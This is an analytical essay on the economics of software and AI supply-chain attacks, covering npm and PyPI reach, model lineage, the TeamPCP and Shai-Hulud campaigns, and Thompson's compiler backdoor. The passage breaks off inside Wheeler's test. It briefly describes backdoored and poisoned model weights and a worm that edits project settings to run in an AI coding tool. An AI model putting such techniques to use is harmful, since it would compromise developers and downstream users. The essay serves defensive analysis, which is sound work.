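# Why attacks on trusted software and AI dependencies scale better than direct attacks

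## How attacks on suppliers and attacks on targets are compared

A direct attack targets the victim's own systems, accounts or staff, for example by guessing a password, deceiving an employee or finding a hole in a server. A supply-chain attack goes through something the victim gets from someone else, usually software. The attacker alters it where its makers produce or store it, and the victim then brings the altered copy into its own systems. Many people in computer security believe that going through suppliers takes an attacker fewer resources per victim, and that the spread of AI systems widens the difference because they draw on even more outside material than ordinary programs do. Testing that belief requires defining what a supplier is and what counts as attacking one, and measuring the resources used in both kinds of attack on the same scale.

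Suppliers matter because few developers write a program from scratch. Open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, can make up more than 90% of a commercial application, according to *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023). A dependency is an outside component that a system needs in order to build or run. The people who make a component are upstream, and the people who use it are downstream.

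### From an install command to running code

A developer building a web application in JavaScript wants a library that draws charts, so she types "npm install" and the library's name. npm is a package manager, a program that downloads software components, in this case from a public registry also called npm. It downloads the chart library, then the packages that library needs, then the packages those need, and so on until it has them all. These additional packages include transitive dependencies, meaning dependencies of a dependency. The developer never chose them and may never see their names. Each has at least one maintainer, a person with the right to publish new versions. Python's package manager, pip, works the same way with a registry called PyPI.

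The downloaded code can run during installation or later, when the application runs. Many npm packages include install scripts, small programs that prepare the package for use, for instance by compiling part of it. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), earlier versions of npm ran dependencies' install scripts automatically, so a malicious package could act before the developer had used it. Version 12, released in July 2026, reversed that default. A dependency's install script now runs only if the project has approved that package, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). npm also no longer fetches dependencies from code repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. The install command silently skips unapproved scripts, according to npm's documentation.

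Older accounts of what an install command does are therefore out of date on this point, but the change covers only installation. The code in the chart library and its dependencies still runs when the application starts and loads them. The process never required the developer to check what any of that code does. Implicit trust means running or relying on a component without being required to make that check.

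An AI application has the same kinds of dependencies as other software, plus some of its own. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries cooperate, lists what an inventory of an AI system should contain. Because the group treats AI systems as software first, its list includes the ordinary inventory of packages, then adds entries for models, datasets and infrastructure.

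Suppose a company builds an assistant for its customer-service staff around an openly available language model. It installs packages to load and run the model, and these bring in transitive dependencies. Ladisa and colleagues mention a case in which attackers used such a dependency to slip malicious code into a nightly build (an automatic preview release) of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. The company then downloads the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, from a registry such as the Hugging Face model hub. The download also includes a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works on, and sometimes program code. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that this code can run when the model loads.

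To improve the model, the company may add an adapter, a small file of weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering its original weights. It may also train the model further on a dataset that someone else compiled, which creates a risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker places chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. If the assistant must also take actions, such as looking up an order, it becomes an AI agent and needs tool servers and skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new functions or instructions. The AI components are therefore packages, weights, tokenizers, adapters, datasets, tool servers and skills.

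Some of these cause harm as ordinary code. Weights, adapters and datasets can also cause harm through the model's behaviour, for example with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Models also have something very like transitive dependencies, because a model may be fine-tuned from an earlier model or trained on its outputs. The G7 group's inventory has a field for this lineage. A company that chooses a fine-tuned model from a hub also gets whatever survives from the earlier model, perhaps without knowing it.

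### What counts as a supply-chain attack

*SoK* (Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2024) found that the literature does not clearly distinguish supply-chain attacks from other attacks on software, and proposed a four-step pattern to distinguish them. The attacker compromises a weak point in the supply chain, uses it to alter a component, waits for the alteration to reach users, and exploits it on their systems.

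One example of this pattern is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose monitoring software ran in many firms and government agencies. The attackers exploited a weakness in SolarWinds' build infrastructure, which turns source code into a finished product, to insert malicious code while the product was being compiled. SolarWinds then shipped the product to its customers, including the US tax service and NASA, and the attackers used the inserted code to take control of affected machines. ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also requires a supply chain attack to include at least two attacks, one on a supplier and one on a customer.

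Both definitions exclude attacks that exploit accidental flaws in suppliers' software, though the public often calls these supply-chain attacks too. When a popular dependency contains such a flaw, attackers can exploit it in every product that includes the dependency. The standard example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that came to light in 2021. Exploiting it was not a supply-chain attack under Okafor and colleagues' definition, which requires the attacker to introduce the upstream change and then exploit it downstream, because nobody planted Log4Shell. ENISA likewise excludes the attacks involving Centreon, a maker of monitoring software. Attackers spent three years breaking into French IT providers through outdated copies of Centreon's product, but they never compromised Centreon itself, and the flaws were unintentional.

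An attack that exploits a software flaw can still be a supply-chain attack if the attacker uses the flaw to get into the supplier. ENISA counts the 2021 attack on Kaseya, whose software lets service firms manage their clients' computers, as a supply-chain attack. The attackers exploited a flaw in that software and then used the trusted connection to install ransomware on the clients' computers. Unlike in the Centreon case, the victims received malware through a supplier they trusted.

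Some sources use the term "supply-chain attack" more loosely. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) groups the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as Log4Shell with the insertion of malicious code, as do some breach statistics. Sources also disagree about packages with misleading names. Attackers often publish a new package whose name resembles that of a popular one and wait for somebody to confuse the two. Ladisa and colleagues count this as a supply-chain attack, and probably the most common kind. ENISA doesn't, because the attacker has compromised neither an existing package nor the registry.

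These choices greatly affect the numbers. ENISA found 24 supply-chain attacks between January 2020 and early July 2021. For 2020–2021, *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023) cites a figure of more than 12,000 from Sonatype, a company that sells supply-chain security tools. The difference in dates can't explain a 500-fold gap, so the two figures almost certainly cover different kinds of event. ENISA warned that misclassifying incidents leads to mistaken conclusions about trends, and a chart of rising "supply-chain attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

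The strict definition is more useful for comparing the effort attacks take, because it separates attacks that exploit accidental flaws from those that alter a component. An attacker who exploits an accidental flaw doesn't need to compromise a supplier, but has to find and reach each vulnerable installation. An attacker who alters a component has to compromise the supplier first, after which victims download the malicious version themselves.

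### The cost of one usable victim

Attacking suppliers scales better than attacking targets directly if it requires fewer resources per usable victim. A victim is usable if access to it serves the attacker's purpose. A malicious package may also land on machines that don't qualify, such as a student's laptop or a test machine that holds nothing of interest.

Criminal markets already reckon by the victim. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) describes wholesalers who sold access to infected computers at $1 to $20 per victim. Those were prices for ordinary machines some years ago and give no idea of what entry to a well-defended company costs, but they do show that the unit is a natural one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a profit-seeking attacker in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times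 the number of victims, minus the fixed cost of preparing it. If a victim is worth the same by either route, the attacker should prefer whichever route delivers victims more cheaply. The comparison is then between these two quantities:

F / (N × w × u) + m   against   c / p

The upstream cost is on the left and the direct cost is on the right. The table explains each term and gives it an invented value for a worked example.

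| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| F | cost of compromising the component once | $200,000 |
| N | reach: the number of installations that take the component from the source in question | 100,000 |
| w | share of the N installations that take the malicious version | 0.5% |
| u | share of the compromised installations that give usable access | 10% |
| m | further cost per usable victim | $1,000 |
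| c | cost of one direct attempt | $10,000 |
| p | chance that a direct attempt yields usable access | 20% |

Of the 100,000 installations, 0.5%, or 500, take the malicious version. A tenth of those give usable access, leaving the attacker with 50 victims. The fixed cost of $200,000 is therefore $4,000 per victim, and a further $1,000 each brings the total to $5,000. Direct attacks succeed one time in five, so the attacker needs five attempts on average and pays $50,000 per victim, ten times as much as when attacking through the supplier.

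If somebody notices the malicious version quickly and only 0.01% of installations take it, the attacker compromises ten installations and gets one usable victim, at a cost of $201,000. The direct route would cost about a quarter as much, even though the component is as popular as before. With these numbers, the two routes break even at about four usable victims, or a w of roughly 0.04%. Only the product of N, w and u enters the formula, so the result is the same whether victims are scarce because few installations take the bad version or because few of those installations are usable.

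As the number of victims grows, each one's share of F approaches zero, but the cost per victim never falls below m, which covers sorting the useful installations from the useless and exploiting the useful ones. If m alone exceeds c/p, the supplier route cannot be cheaper than direct attacks, however many victims it reaches.

A fair comparison counts costs the same way for both kinds of attack. The direct cost, c divided by p, includes failed attempts, so F has to include them too. If an attempt to compromise a maintainer costs $50,000 and works one time in four, F is $200,000. Direct attacks can also have a fixed cost that the attacker spreads over many targets. Someone who pays $200,000 to find a flaw and tries it on 1,000 organisations adds only $200 to the cost of each attempt. Mass exploitation of an accidental flaw can therefore be very cheap per victim without compromising any supplier,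 so the comparison has to include direct attacks of this kind as well as the laborious break-in at one company.

This comparison assumes that the attacker will accept any victims. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers who want breadth, meaning many victims of modest value, from those who want depth, meaning one valuable target such as a bank. For an attacker who wants depth, the other 49 victims in the example are worth nothing. The attacker spends the whole $200,000 on one target, and the attack fails unless that target uses the component and installs the malicious version. Attacking a supplier to reach a single target can still make sense if the target is hard to enter directly. If a direct attack had a 2% chance of success instead of 20%, a direct victim would cost $500,000, and spending $201,000 to get in through a supplier would look reasonable. But the attacker would then be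 choosing the supplier because the target is well defended, not because supplier attacks scale.

Attackers with particular targets in mind are fairly common. ENISA reports that the security community attributed around half of the agency's 24 cases to known "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are well-resourced attackers who patiently pursue chosen targets. Ladisa and colleagues note that malicious code in a widely used component can stay inactive except in the environments its author cares about. So a large number of installations does not show that the attacker wanted many victims.

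One victim can also be worth far more than the rest if it is itself a supplier. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* recounts the 2023 attack on 3CX, in which the attackers had already planted a backdoor in X_Trader, a Trading Technologies program. A 3CX employee installed X_Trader on his personal computer, and the attackers used his connection to enter 3CX's systems, where they carried out another supply-chain attack. A victim of this sort lowers F for the next attack, an effect the formula has no term for.

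Most disagreement about supply-chain attacks is over the size of these terms. The share w depends heavily on the exposure window, the time between the release of a malicious version and its removal, and u depends on who installs it. AI could lower F, m or c, and the outcome depends on which falls furthest. Some terms are also related. Carlini and colleagues observe that the systems with the most users tend to be the best protected, which would make F rise with N. They add that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. If compromising a component works the same way, the fixed cost per installation falls as reach grows. In open source it may fall steeply because, as Ladisa and colleagues note, even heavily used projects get little money and few contributors, and their maintainers struggle to run them securely.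 Carlini and colleagues have in mind products like Windows and iOS, which have large security teams, whereas a chart library with 100,000 installations may have one unpaid maintainer.

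## The argument from reuse: one compromise reaches many users

A supplier attack spreads one fixed cost over everyone who takes the altered component, so the simplest argument for it rests on reach, the N in the cost formula. Suppose the component in the worked example had 10 million installations instead of 100,000. The supplier attack would still break even with a direct attack at about four usable victims, but the attacker would get them if only four installations in a million took the malicious version. Even if the more popular component cost ten times as much to compromise, 41 installations in a million would be enough. If this argument is right, reach determines whether the supplier attack comes out ahead, and the other terms only affect by how much.

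### Costs that grow with the number of victims

The economics behind this argument come from *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), which classifies attacks by how their cost grows. Let C(x) be the cost of attacking x people. In a non-scalable attack, each target takes separate effort, so C(2x) = 2C(x). In a scalable attack, C(2x) < 2C(x), and the second half of the targets often costs almost nothing to attack. Doubling the number of targets doubles the reward in both cases, so only the scalable attacker's profit more than doubles.

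Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer merely broke even, a rival who spends one hour of minimum-wage labour on each target could reach 386 people for the same money. Her personal attention makes people more likely to fall for the attack. In an experiment Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and tailored ones fooled 72%. But a 4.5-fold improvement doesn't make up for reaching 900,000 times fewer people. She has to find victims who are worth far more than the average, and be able to recognise them beforehand. Even if her victims are worth 1,000 times as much as the spammer's, she must succeed more than ten times as often to beat him if he reaches 10,000 times as many people.

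Direct attacks can also be scalable in Herley's sense. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) lists phishing, viruses, worms and booby-trapped web pages as scalable attacks, and most of these target the victim directly. Supplier attacks are only partly scalable, because the attacker spends m again for every usable victim. In the worked example, going from 50 victims to 100 raises the total cost by only a fifth, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 nearly doubles it.

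Reuse gives attackers a higher success rate than an ordinary mass attack. Bulk email almost always fails. One fake greeting card campaign that Herley cites infected fewer than four machines per million messages. A package manager delivers the altered component to people who asked for it, so the attacker can reach as many people as a mass mailing without having to persuade any of them. I think this is the most important advantage of attacking through a supplier, and it doesn't depend on any particular estimate of F.

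Herley also names two limits on mass attacks. An attack that reaches millions of people is easily noticed, which tends to shorten the exposure window and lower w. Access is also hard to turn into money. Herley's 2016 paper cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines. At that price, the 500 installations in the worked example would bring in at most $90, against a fixed cost of $200,000. A mass attack is profitable only if some of the machines hold something more valuable than an ordinary consumer's files, which is one reason the attackers described below went after developers' credentials.

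### How much of npm a few accounts reach

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known measurement of reach in a software registry. The researchers collected the metadata of every release on npm up to April 2018, covering 676,539 packages, 199,327 maintainers and about 4.5 million direct dependencies. They then built a graph with an arrow from each package to every package it directly depends on. Following the arrows forwards from a package finds all the other packages its users must trust, while following them backwards finds all the packages an attacker could affect by altering it.

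In 2018, an average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers once transitive dependencies were counted. An attacker could reach far more packages through some than through others. Each of the five most influential packages reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018.

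Zimmermann and colleagues also asked how many accounts an attacker would need to reach most of npm. They chose accounts one at a time, always taking the one that added the most new packages. Twenty accounts reached more than half the registry, and each further account added little. This method doesn't always find the best combination, so the true minimum may be lower.

The averages are less reliable than these counts. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the average package affects about 230 others and depends on about 80. By their definitions, the two averages should be equal, because both count every pair in which one package depends on the other. The finding that a few packages affect a disproportionate number of others doesn't depend on either average.

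A bigger problem is that they counted packages, whereas N counts installations. A package that nobody has installed for years counts as much in their graph as one that runs in a bank. The graph also shows which packages depend on others, but not which versions they accept. A project with a lock file, which fixes the exact version of every dependency until somebody regenerates the file, will not install a malicious release as soon as it appears. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) explains that package maintainers have less control, because they can fix the versions of their direct dependencies but not of the transitive ones. The npm figures therefore give an upper limit on what one malicious release could affect, and the actual number depends on w.

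Attackers at the time did not target the packages with the greatest reach. In 2018, one attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, a small utility, to hand over publishing rights. Event-stream reached 5,466 packages, and 1,165 others reached at least as many. Another attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to alter eslint-scope, part of a tool for checking code. It reached more than 100,000 packages, including those that use it only during development, but 347 others still ranked above it. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that worse attacks were possible. The most influential packages may also have been harder to take over, in which case F rises with reach and the attackers chose sensibly.

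These figures come from 2018 data. By July 2025 npm held more than 3.5 million packages, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025), about five times as many as in that data. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2018 averages of 79 packages and 39 maintainers as a description of npm today. Every measure of concentration was rising when the data ended, but that is weak evidence about the much larger current registry. The graph also doesn't reflect the limits that npm version 12 puts on install scripts.

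npm is also an extreme case. Zimmermann and colleagues note that the core of Spring, a popular framework for web applications in Java, brought in ten transitive dependencies, while Express, a JavaScript counterpart, brought in 47. Researchers have since drawn similar graphs elsewhere. Ogenrwot et al. (2025), in *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*, mapped 1.3 million nodes and 20.9 million dependency links in Java's main registry, in order to study how the loss of a few central components would spread. The shape of the problem is general, but nobody should carry npm's numbers over to another registry.

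### Base models and gateways

AI models also descend from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that some have a great many direct descendants and that some lines of descent run through many generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by changing another model's weights, for example by further training, by merging them with a second model's, or by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Using the same architecture or code isn't enough.

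*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) tested a way of predicting model performance on 143 models that all descend from a single release, Qwen 2.5-7B, an openly available language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model with the most links to others was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. Many models can therefore depend on one in the middle of the family tree, as well as on the one at its root. Because the models were chosen from one family, the sample can't show what share of the hub descends from Qwen or any other base model.

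A compromise spreads differently through AI models than through npm packages, because a derived model is a copy. If an attacker alters a popular package today, projects that depend on it may download the change tomorrow, but altering a base model puts only new downloads and new descendants at risk, since models already derived from it stay as they were. When a registry removes a malicious package, new installations stop getting it, but removing a bad base model leaves every existing descendant in place. An attacker who wants the whole family must therefore act before anyone knows that the model will be popular, and must plant something that survives further training. Both conditions make the huge number of descendants a poor guide to N.

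Concentration is more immediate in the programs around the models. Each company that sells access to a language model has its own interface and issues its own API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer. An application that uses several models would normally need separate code for each one. LiteLLM, an open-source Python library, provides a single interface to them, so a developer can switch providers without rewriting the application. It needs the keys for every provider the application uses. An attacker who compromises LiteLLM can therefore collect keys to many companies' services without breaking into any of those companies. Researchers at Sonatype made this point after an attacker compromised LiteLLM in March 2026.

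### Victims who become suppliers

The 3CX attack grew out of an earlier attack on another supplier. One attack can also lead to another in a package registry when a victim is a maintainer, because an attacker who steals that person's publishing credentials can alter more components without repeating the work of the first compromise.

Suppose each compromised package leads, on average, to R further compromised packages. If R is 0.5, one compromised package leads to a total of two, counting itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2). If R is 0.9, the total is ten. If R is above 1, the number grows until somebody intervenes or the attack runs out of new packages. With R at 2, the attacker holds 63 packages after five rounds, and the original $200,000 comes to about $3,200 per package. The average npm maintainer controlled almost 4.5 packages in 2018, according to Zimmermann and colleagues, so R would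 reach about 1 if every four or five compromised packages led to one stolen maintainer account.

TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025, carried out a campaign in March 2026 that shows one compromise leading to another. It began with Trivy, a program from the company Aqua that developers use to scan their software for security flaws. Such scanners often run inside automated build systems, which may also hold publishing credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* gives the order of events:

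- **1 March:** Aqua's first compromise became public. The company replaced its credentials over several days but did not revoke all the old ones at once. Aqua says the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.
- **19 March:** TeamPCP compromised Trivy and its related GitHub Actions, which are automated tasks that run when a project builds or tests its code.
- **23 March:** The group compromised GitHub Actions and code-editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company.
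- **24 March:** It uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. They contained a program that stole credentials and another that installed further malware.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, reported the malicious code in LiteLLM after it disrupted his machine. PyPI no longer offers the two affected versions.

The evidence for compounding is strongest at the first step, where Aqua itself confirmed that the 19 March attack followed from its incomplete response to the earlier one. Help Net Security connects the later attacks through the group behind them and its methods. It traces the LiteLLM release to a compromised maintainer account but doesn't say how the attackers got into it. The article gives no download counts and names no organisation that lost data through LiteLLM. It establishes that one group took over three suppliers within six days, which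 suggests a low F for the second and third, but it doesn't show how many usable victims the group gained.

### Worms that publish themselves

TeamPCP seems to have chosen its next supplier by hand. A package worm automates that step. When a developer or a build system runs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for publishing credentials. If it finds any, it looks up which packages they can be used to publish and releases infected versions of them. The people who install those versions become the next victims.

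The Shai-Hulud worm first spread through npm in September 2025, and a second version followed in November. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by the monitoring software company Datadog that the second version compromised 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. The worm posted stolen data in public GitHub repositories and needed no central server to direct it. It was built to destroy files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, although Datadog did not show that this happened on every infected machine.

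Those totals come to about 25,000 weekly downloads per package. The average may hide a few very popular packages, but it suggests that a worm can reach many users through many moderately popular ones. That weakens one of the better objections to the argument from reuse, that the most widely used components are also the best defended, because the attacker doesn't have to compromise any of them. But 20 million weekly downloads doesn't mean 20 million victims, since automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and most downloads in a given week may have come before or after the infected version was available.

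Variants of the worm were still spreading a year later. In August 2026 researchers documented one in hundreds of npm packages, and in October it reached the package developers use to build on Tensorlake, a cloud service for running applications. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone added malicious files to the project's public code under a maintainer's name on 7 October. The next day the project's own release process published them as version 0.5.144, which npm has since withdrawn.

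The security company Socket found that the Tensorlake worm could republish a victim's other packages with provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who built them and how. This evidence is accurate but of little use when the attacker controls the account that built the packages. The worm also made recovery harder by repeatedly checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and, if the owner had revoked it, running commands that were probably meant to destroy data.

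The malicious code started from an install script, which npm version 12 would have blocked by default. But the worm also altered settings files in any code repository it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened the project in the editor VS Code or in Claude Code, an AI programming tool. npm's new rule therefore lowers R by preventing many first infections, but it doesn't block the other ways the worm spreads.

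### Is sharing the same software the problem?

Security researchers were arguing about the dangers of shared software long before package worms appeared. In 2003 their concern was Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate ran on more than 97% of personal computers. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called this a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop. Worms such as Slammer had spread very quickly because nearly all computers shared the same weaknesses. Spare machines offer no protection if they have the same flaw, so Geer and colleagues wanted governments to encourage a mix of operating systems. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case published the report, but said that the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

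Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, distinguished two effects of popularity. Popular products attract more attackers, and infections also spread faster among them because each attempt is more likely to find a suitable machine. The first effect applies directly to popular packages, while the second applies in a changed form to package worms, which need to find another maintainer's credentials.

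In the main reply, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argued that the conventional view "oversimplifies and misleads". They had worked through the question at a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks by what they exploit. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in a machine's setup, and a monoculture reduces these because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and use it everywhere. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and a monoculture makes these worse. Trust attacks exploit trust between machines, and variety can help the attacker here because one weak machine is enough to reach the rest.

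For technology attacks, Birman and Schneider recommended automated diversity, in which the computer randomly rearranges details such as where a program keeps its data in memory. This keeps the benefits of common software, but an exploit that works on one copy crashes another. It is a good defence against worms like Slammer, but it does nothing against a malicious dependency. The dependency's code uses the same functions as the rest of the program and doesn't need to know where anything sits in memory, so it runs equally well on every randomised copy. In this respect, the argument from reuse is stronger for supplier attacks than for the Windows worms that started the debate.

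Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later criticized it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm had infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and protective software. In the cost formula, w was at most 1%. This is a good reason not to equate reach with damage, but an attack through the supplier of a component with 10 million installations is worthwhile at a far smaller w. Schneier also observed that running two systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and gives very little of the diversity that protects a natural population.

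The effect of variety also depends on whether it is between companies or within one. Suppose two interchangeable libraries each have a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of each other. If every company uses the first, there is a 1% chance that all of them are exposed. If half use each, there is a chance of nearly 2% that one half is exposed, and only one in 10,000 that both are. The average company is no safer, but each compromise reaches half as many victims, which doubles the attacker's fixed cost per victim. A single company that uses both libraries in systems that trust each other nearly doubles its own risk, because an attacker can enter through either one.

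## The argument from trust: a dependency runs with its user's authority

Trust explains why an altered component can do harm once reuse has spread it to thousands of machines. An installed component acts with the authority of whoever runs it, so the attacker behind it avoids most of the defences that would stop an outsider. In the cost formula, reuse raises N, while trust raises u, the share of compromised installations that give usable access, and lowers m, the further work each victim requires.

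### Four barriers and what a dependency meets

Someone who attacks a company from outside usually has to get past four barriers, in roughly the order below.

| Barrier | What a direct attacker must do | What a malicious dependency meets |
|---|---|---|
| Network edge | Find a service that accepts outside connections, or trick an employee into opening a way in | Nothing, because the company's own machine fetches the component |
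| Login | Steal or guess credentials, or find a flaw in the check | Nothing, because the code runs inside a program that already has an account |
| Malware screening | Get a hostile program past software that looks for one | A weaker check, because the company expects this code to run |
| Privilege limits | Find a more powerful account, or a flaw that grants more rights | The application's own limits, which may already include what the attacker wants |

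Screening still catches some malicious dependencies, for example when a program suddenly contacts an unfamiliar server. But much of it relies on earlier reports, and a new release has none. Trail of Bits' *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions* points out that ordinary dependency scanners look for known vulnerabilities, so they miss malware that an attacker publishes from a maintainer's account.

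Privilege limits help less than one might expect because operating systems mostly grant permissions to users and whole programs. The chart library from the earlier example runs in the same process as the code that reads the customer database, and can usually open the same files and use the same passwords. Permissions match a library's needs only loosely. For example, Trail of Bits ran Capslock, a tool that lists what a program written in the Go language can do, on a small library that colours text in a terminal. The library and its dependencies contained 41 references to code that reads the state of the system, as well as code that handles files. None of this is malicious, but Go would not stop a later version from misusing the same access.

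Suppose a direct attacker gets past each barrier two times in three, independently of the others. The chance of passing all four is 16/81, or about 20%, which is also the value of p in the worked example. Removing the first two barriers raises it to 44%, and removing screening as well raises it to 67%. This two- to threefold gain is real but small compared with the possible gain from reach. The larger benefit is reduced labour, since only a direct attacker has to work through the barriers again at every victim.

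A component never has more authority than the program that uses it. If the chart library runs in an isolated environment with no stored credentials and no internet access, compromising it gives the attacker almost nothing. The argument is strongest for developers' laptops and automated build systems, which hold publishing credentials and cloud keys and run a lot of other people's code.

Transitive dependencies also run with the user's authority. *DCI* (Albrecht and Reitmann, 2026), a proposal for scoring how trustworthy a package is, draws on earlier work on why confidence should fall as a chain of recommendations gets longer. Yet a package five steps away from anything the developer chose may have the same access as one she picked herself. If each of the 39 maintainers behind an average npm package in 2018 had a 0.1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, there was a 3.8%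 chance that at least one would.

### Code that runs before anyone uses it

A malicious component can run code before anyone calls its functions. Install scripts run during installation, and many packages also have legitimate reasons to run code when a program first loads them, such as preparing tables or registering their functions. In Python, importing a package executes its top-level code, whether or not the program uses anything in it.

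npm version 12 blocks unapproved scripts at installation, but it can't block start-up code without stopping the package from working. An attack on dYdX, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows why that matters. In January 2026 somebody published malicious versions of two packages that developers use to sign transactions and manage wallets on the exchange. As The Hacker News (2026) reports, the npm package stole the secret phrases that control users' wallets. The attacker had put the code in core files that run during normal use. The Python package also stole wallet data and, as soon as a program imported it, began taking commands from a remote server.

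The attacker published both packages with legitimate credentials, probably after taking over a developer's account, although the article doesn't establish how. According to dYdX, the copies in its public GitHub repository were clean. A customer who read the source there before upgrading would have found nothing wrong, because the registry was distributing different code.

### What a signature proves

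Digital signatures are a partial remedy. A publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't show what the file does or whether the person using the key was its rightful owner.

In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers altered the product before the company signed it, so customers received a malicious update with a genuine signature. The signature protected the update only on its way from SolarWinds to customers. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* quotes the developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system, making the general point that properly signed code may still contain a backdoor if a developer is malicious or coerced, or if an attacker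 controls a developer's laptop.

Provenance records narrow the gap by tying a package to its source code. Trail of Bits, which helped build the system for PyPI, found that 86 of the 360 most popular packages there had them. At that time, the standard installation tools didn't check the records automatically, so only people who checked them manually benefited. Such a check could have exposed a mismatch like the one at dYdX, but it doesn't protect against malicious code in the source itself.

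### Thompson's compiler

Even a user who obtains the genuine source code, reads all of it and builds the program herself still depends on whoever supplied her compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. She probably downloaded that too. Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in three stages that a malicious compiler can defeat all of these precautions. He made the argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture.

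He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Writing one is a standard puzzle. Such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra material, a property he needed later.

His next stage concerned compilers written in the language they compile. Suppose a programmer wants to add "\v" to C as the symbol for a vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't recognise "\v", so she can't yet use it in the compiler's source. She writes the character's number, 11, instead and compiles. The new compiler recognises the symbol, so she can now replace the 11 in the source with "\v" and compile again. From then on, every new version gets the correct number from the version that compiled it, so a compiler can pass on information that nobody could find by reading its source code.

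In the last stage, the inherited fact is a backdoor. Thompson made his compiler recognise two programs. When it compiled the Unix login command, it added code that accepted a password known to him as well as the user's real one. When it compiled a new compiler, it added both tricks to the result. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed every trace from the source. Anyone who inspected the source of the login command or the compiler would find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from that clean source wouldn't remove the backdoor, because the installed compiler had to do the rebuilding and would add the same tricks to the new one.

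Thompson concluded in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking source code would change this. His example was a compiler, but an assembler or the low-level code inside a processor would have worked as well and been harder to examine. He wrote in the paper's subtitle, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

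Thompson had also tried the attack. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) reports that the original code, which Cox obtained from Thompson, was 99 lines plus a 20-line script. In the 1970s Thompson got another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. A bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the part of the backdoor that reproduced itself, but by Thompson's account they never found out what it was.

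A subverted compiler is the clearest example of the argument from trust. It bypasses every barrier in the table because its job is to produce the programs that other people run. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) observes that such a compiler behaves normally even while doing harm. It takes in source code and produces a program, so intrusion detection tools have little to detect.

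### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler's paper also offers a test that can expose Thompson's attack. He credits the idea to the programmer Henry Spencer. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code s, and a second, independent compiler T. The test has three steps:

1. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B. Call the result C.
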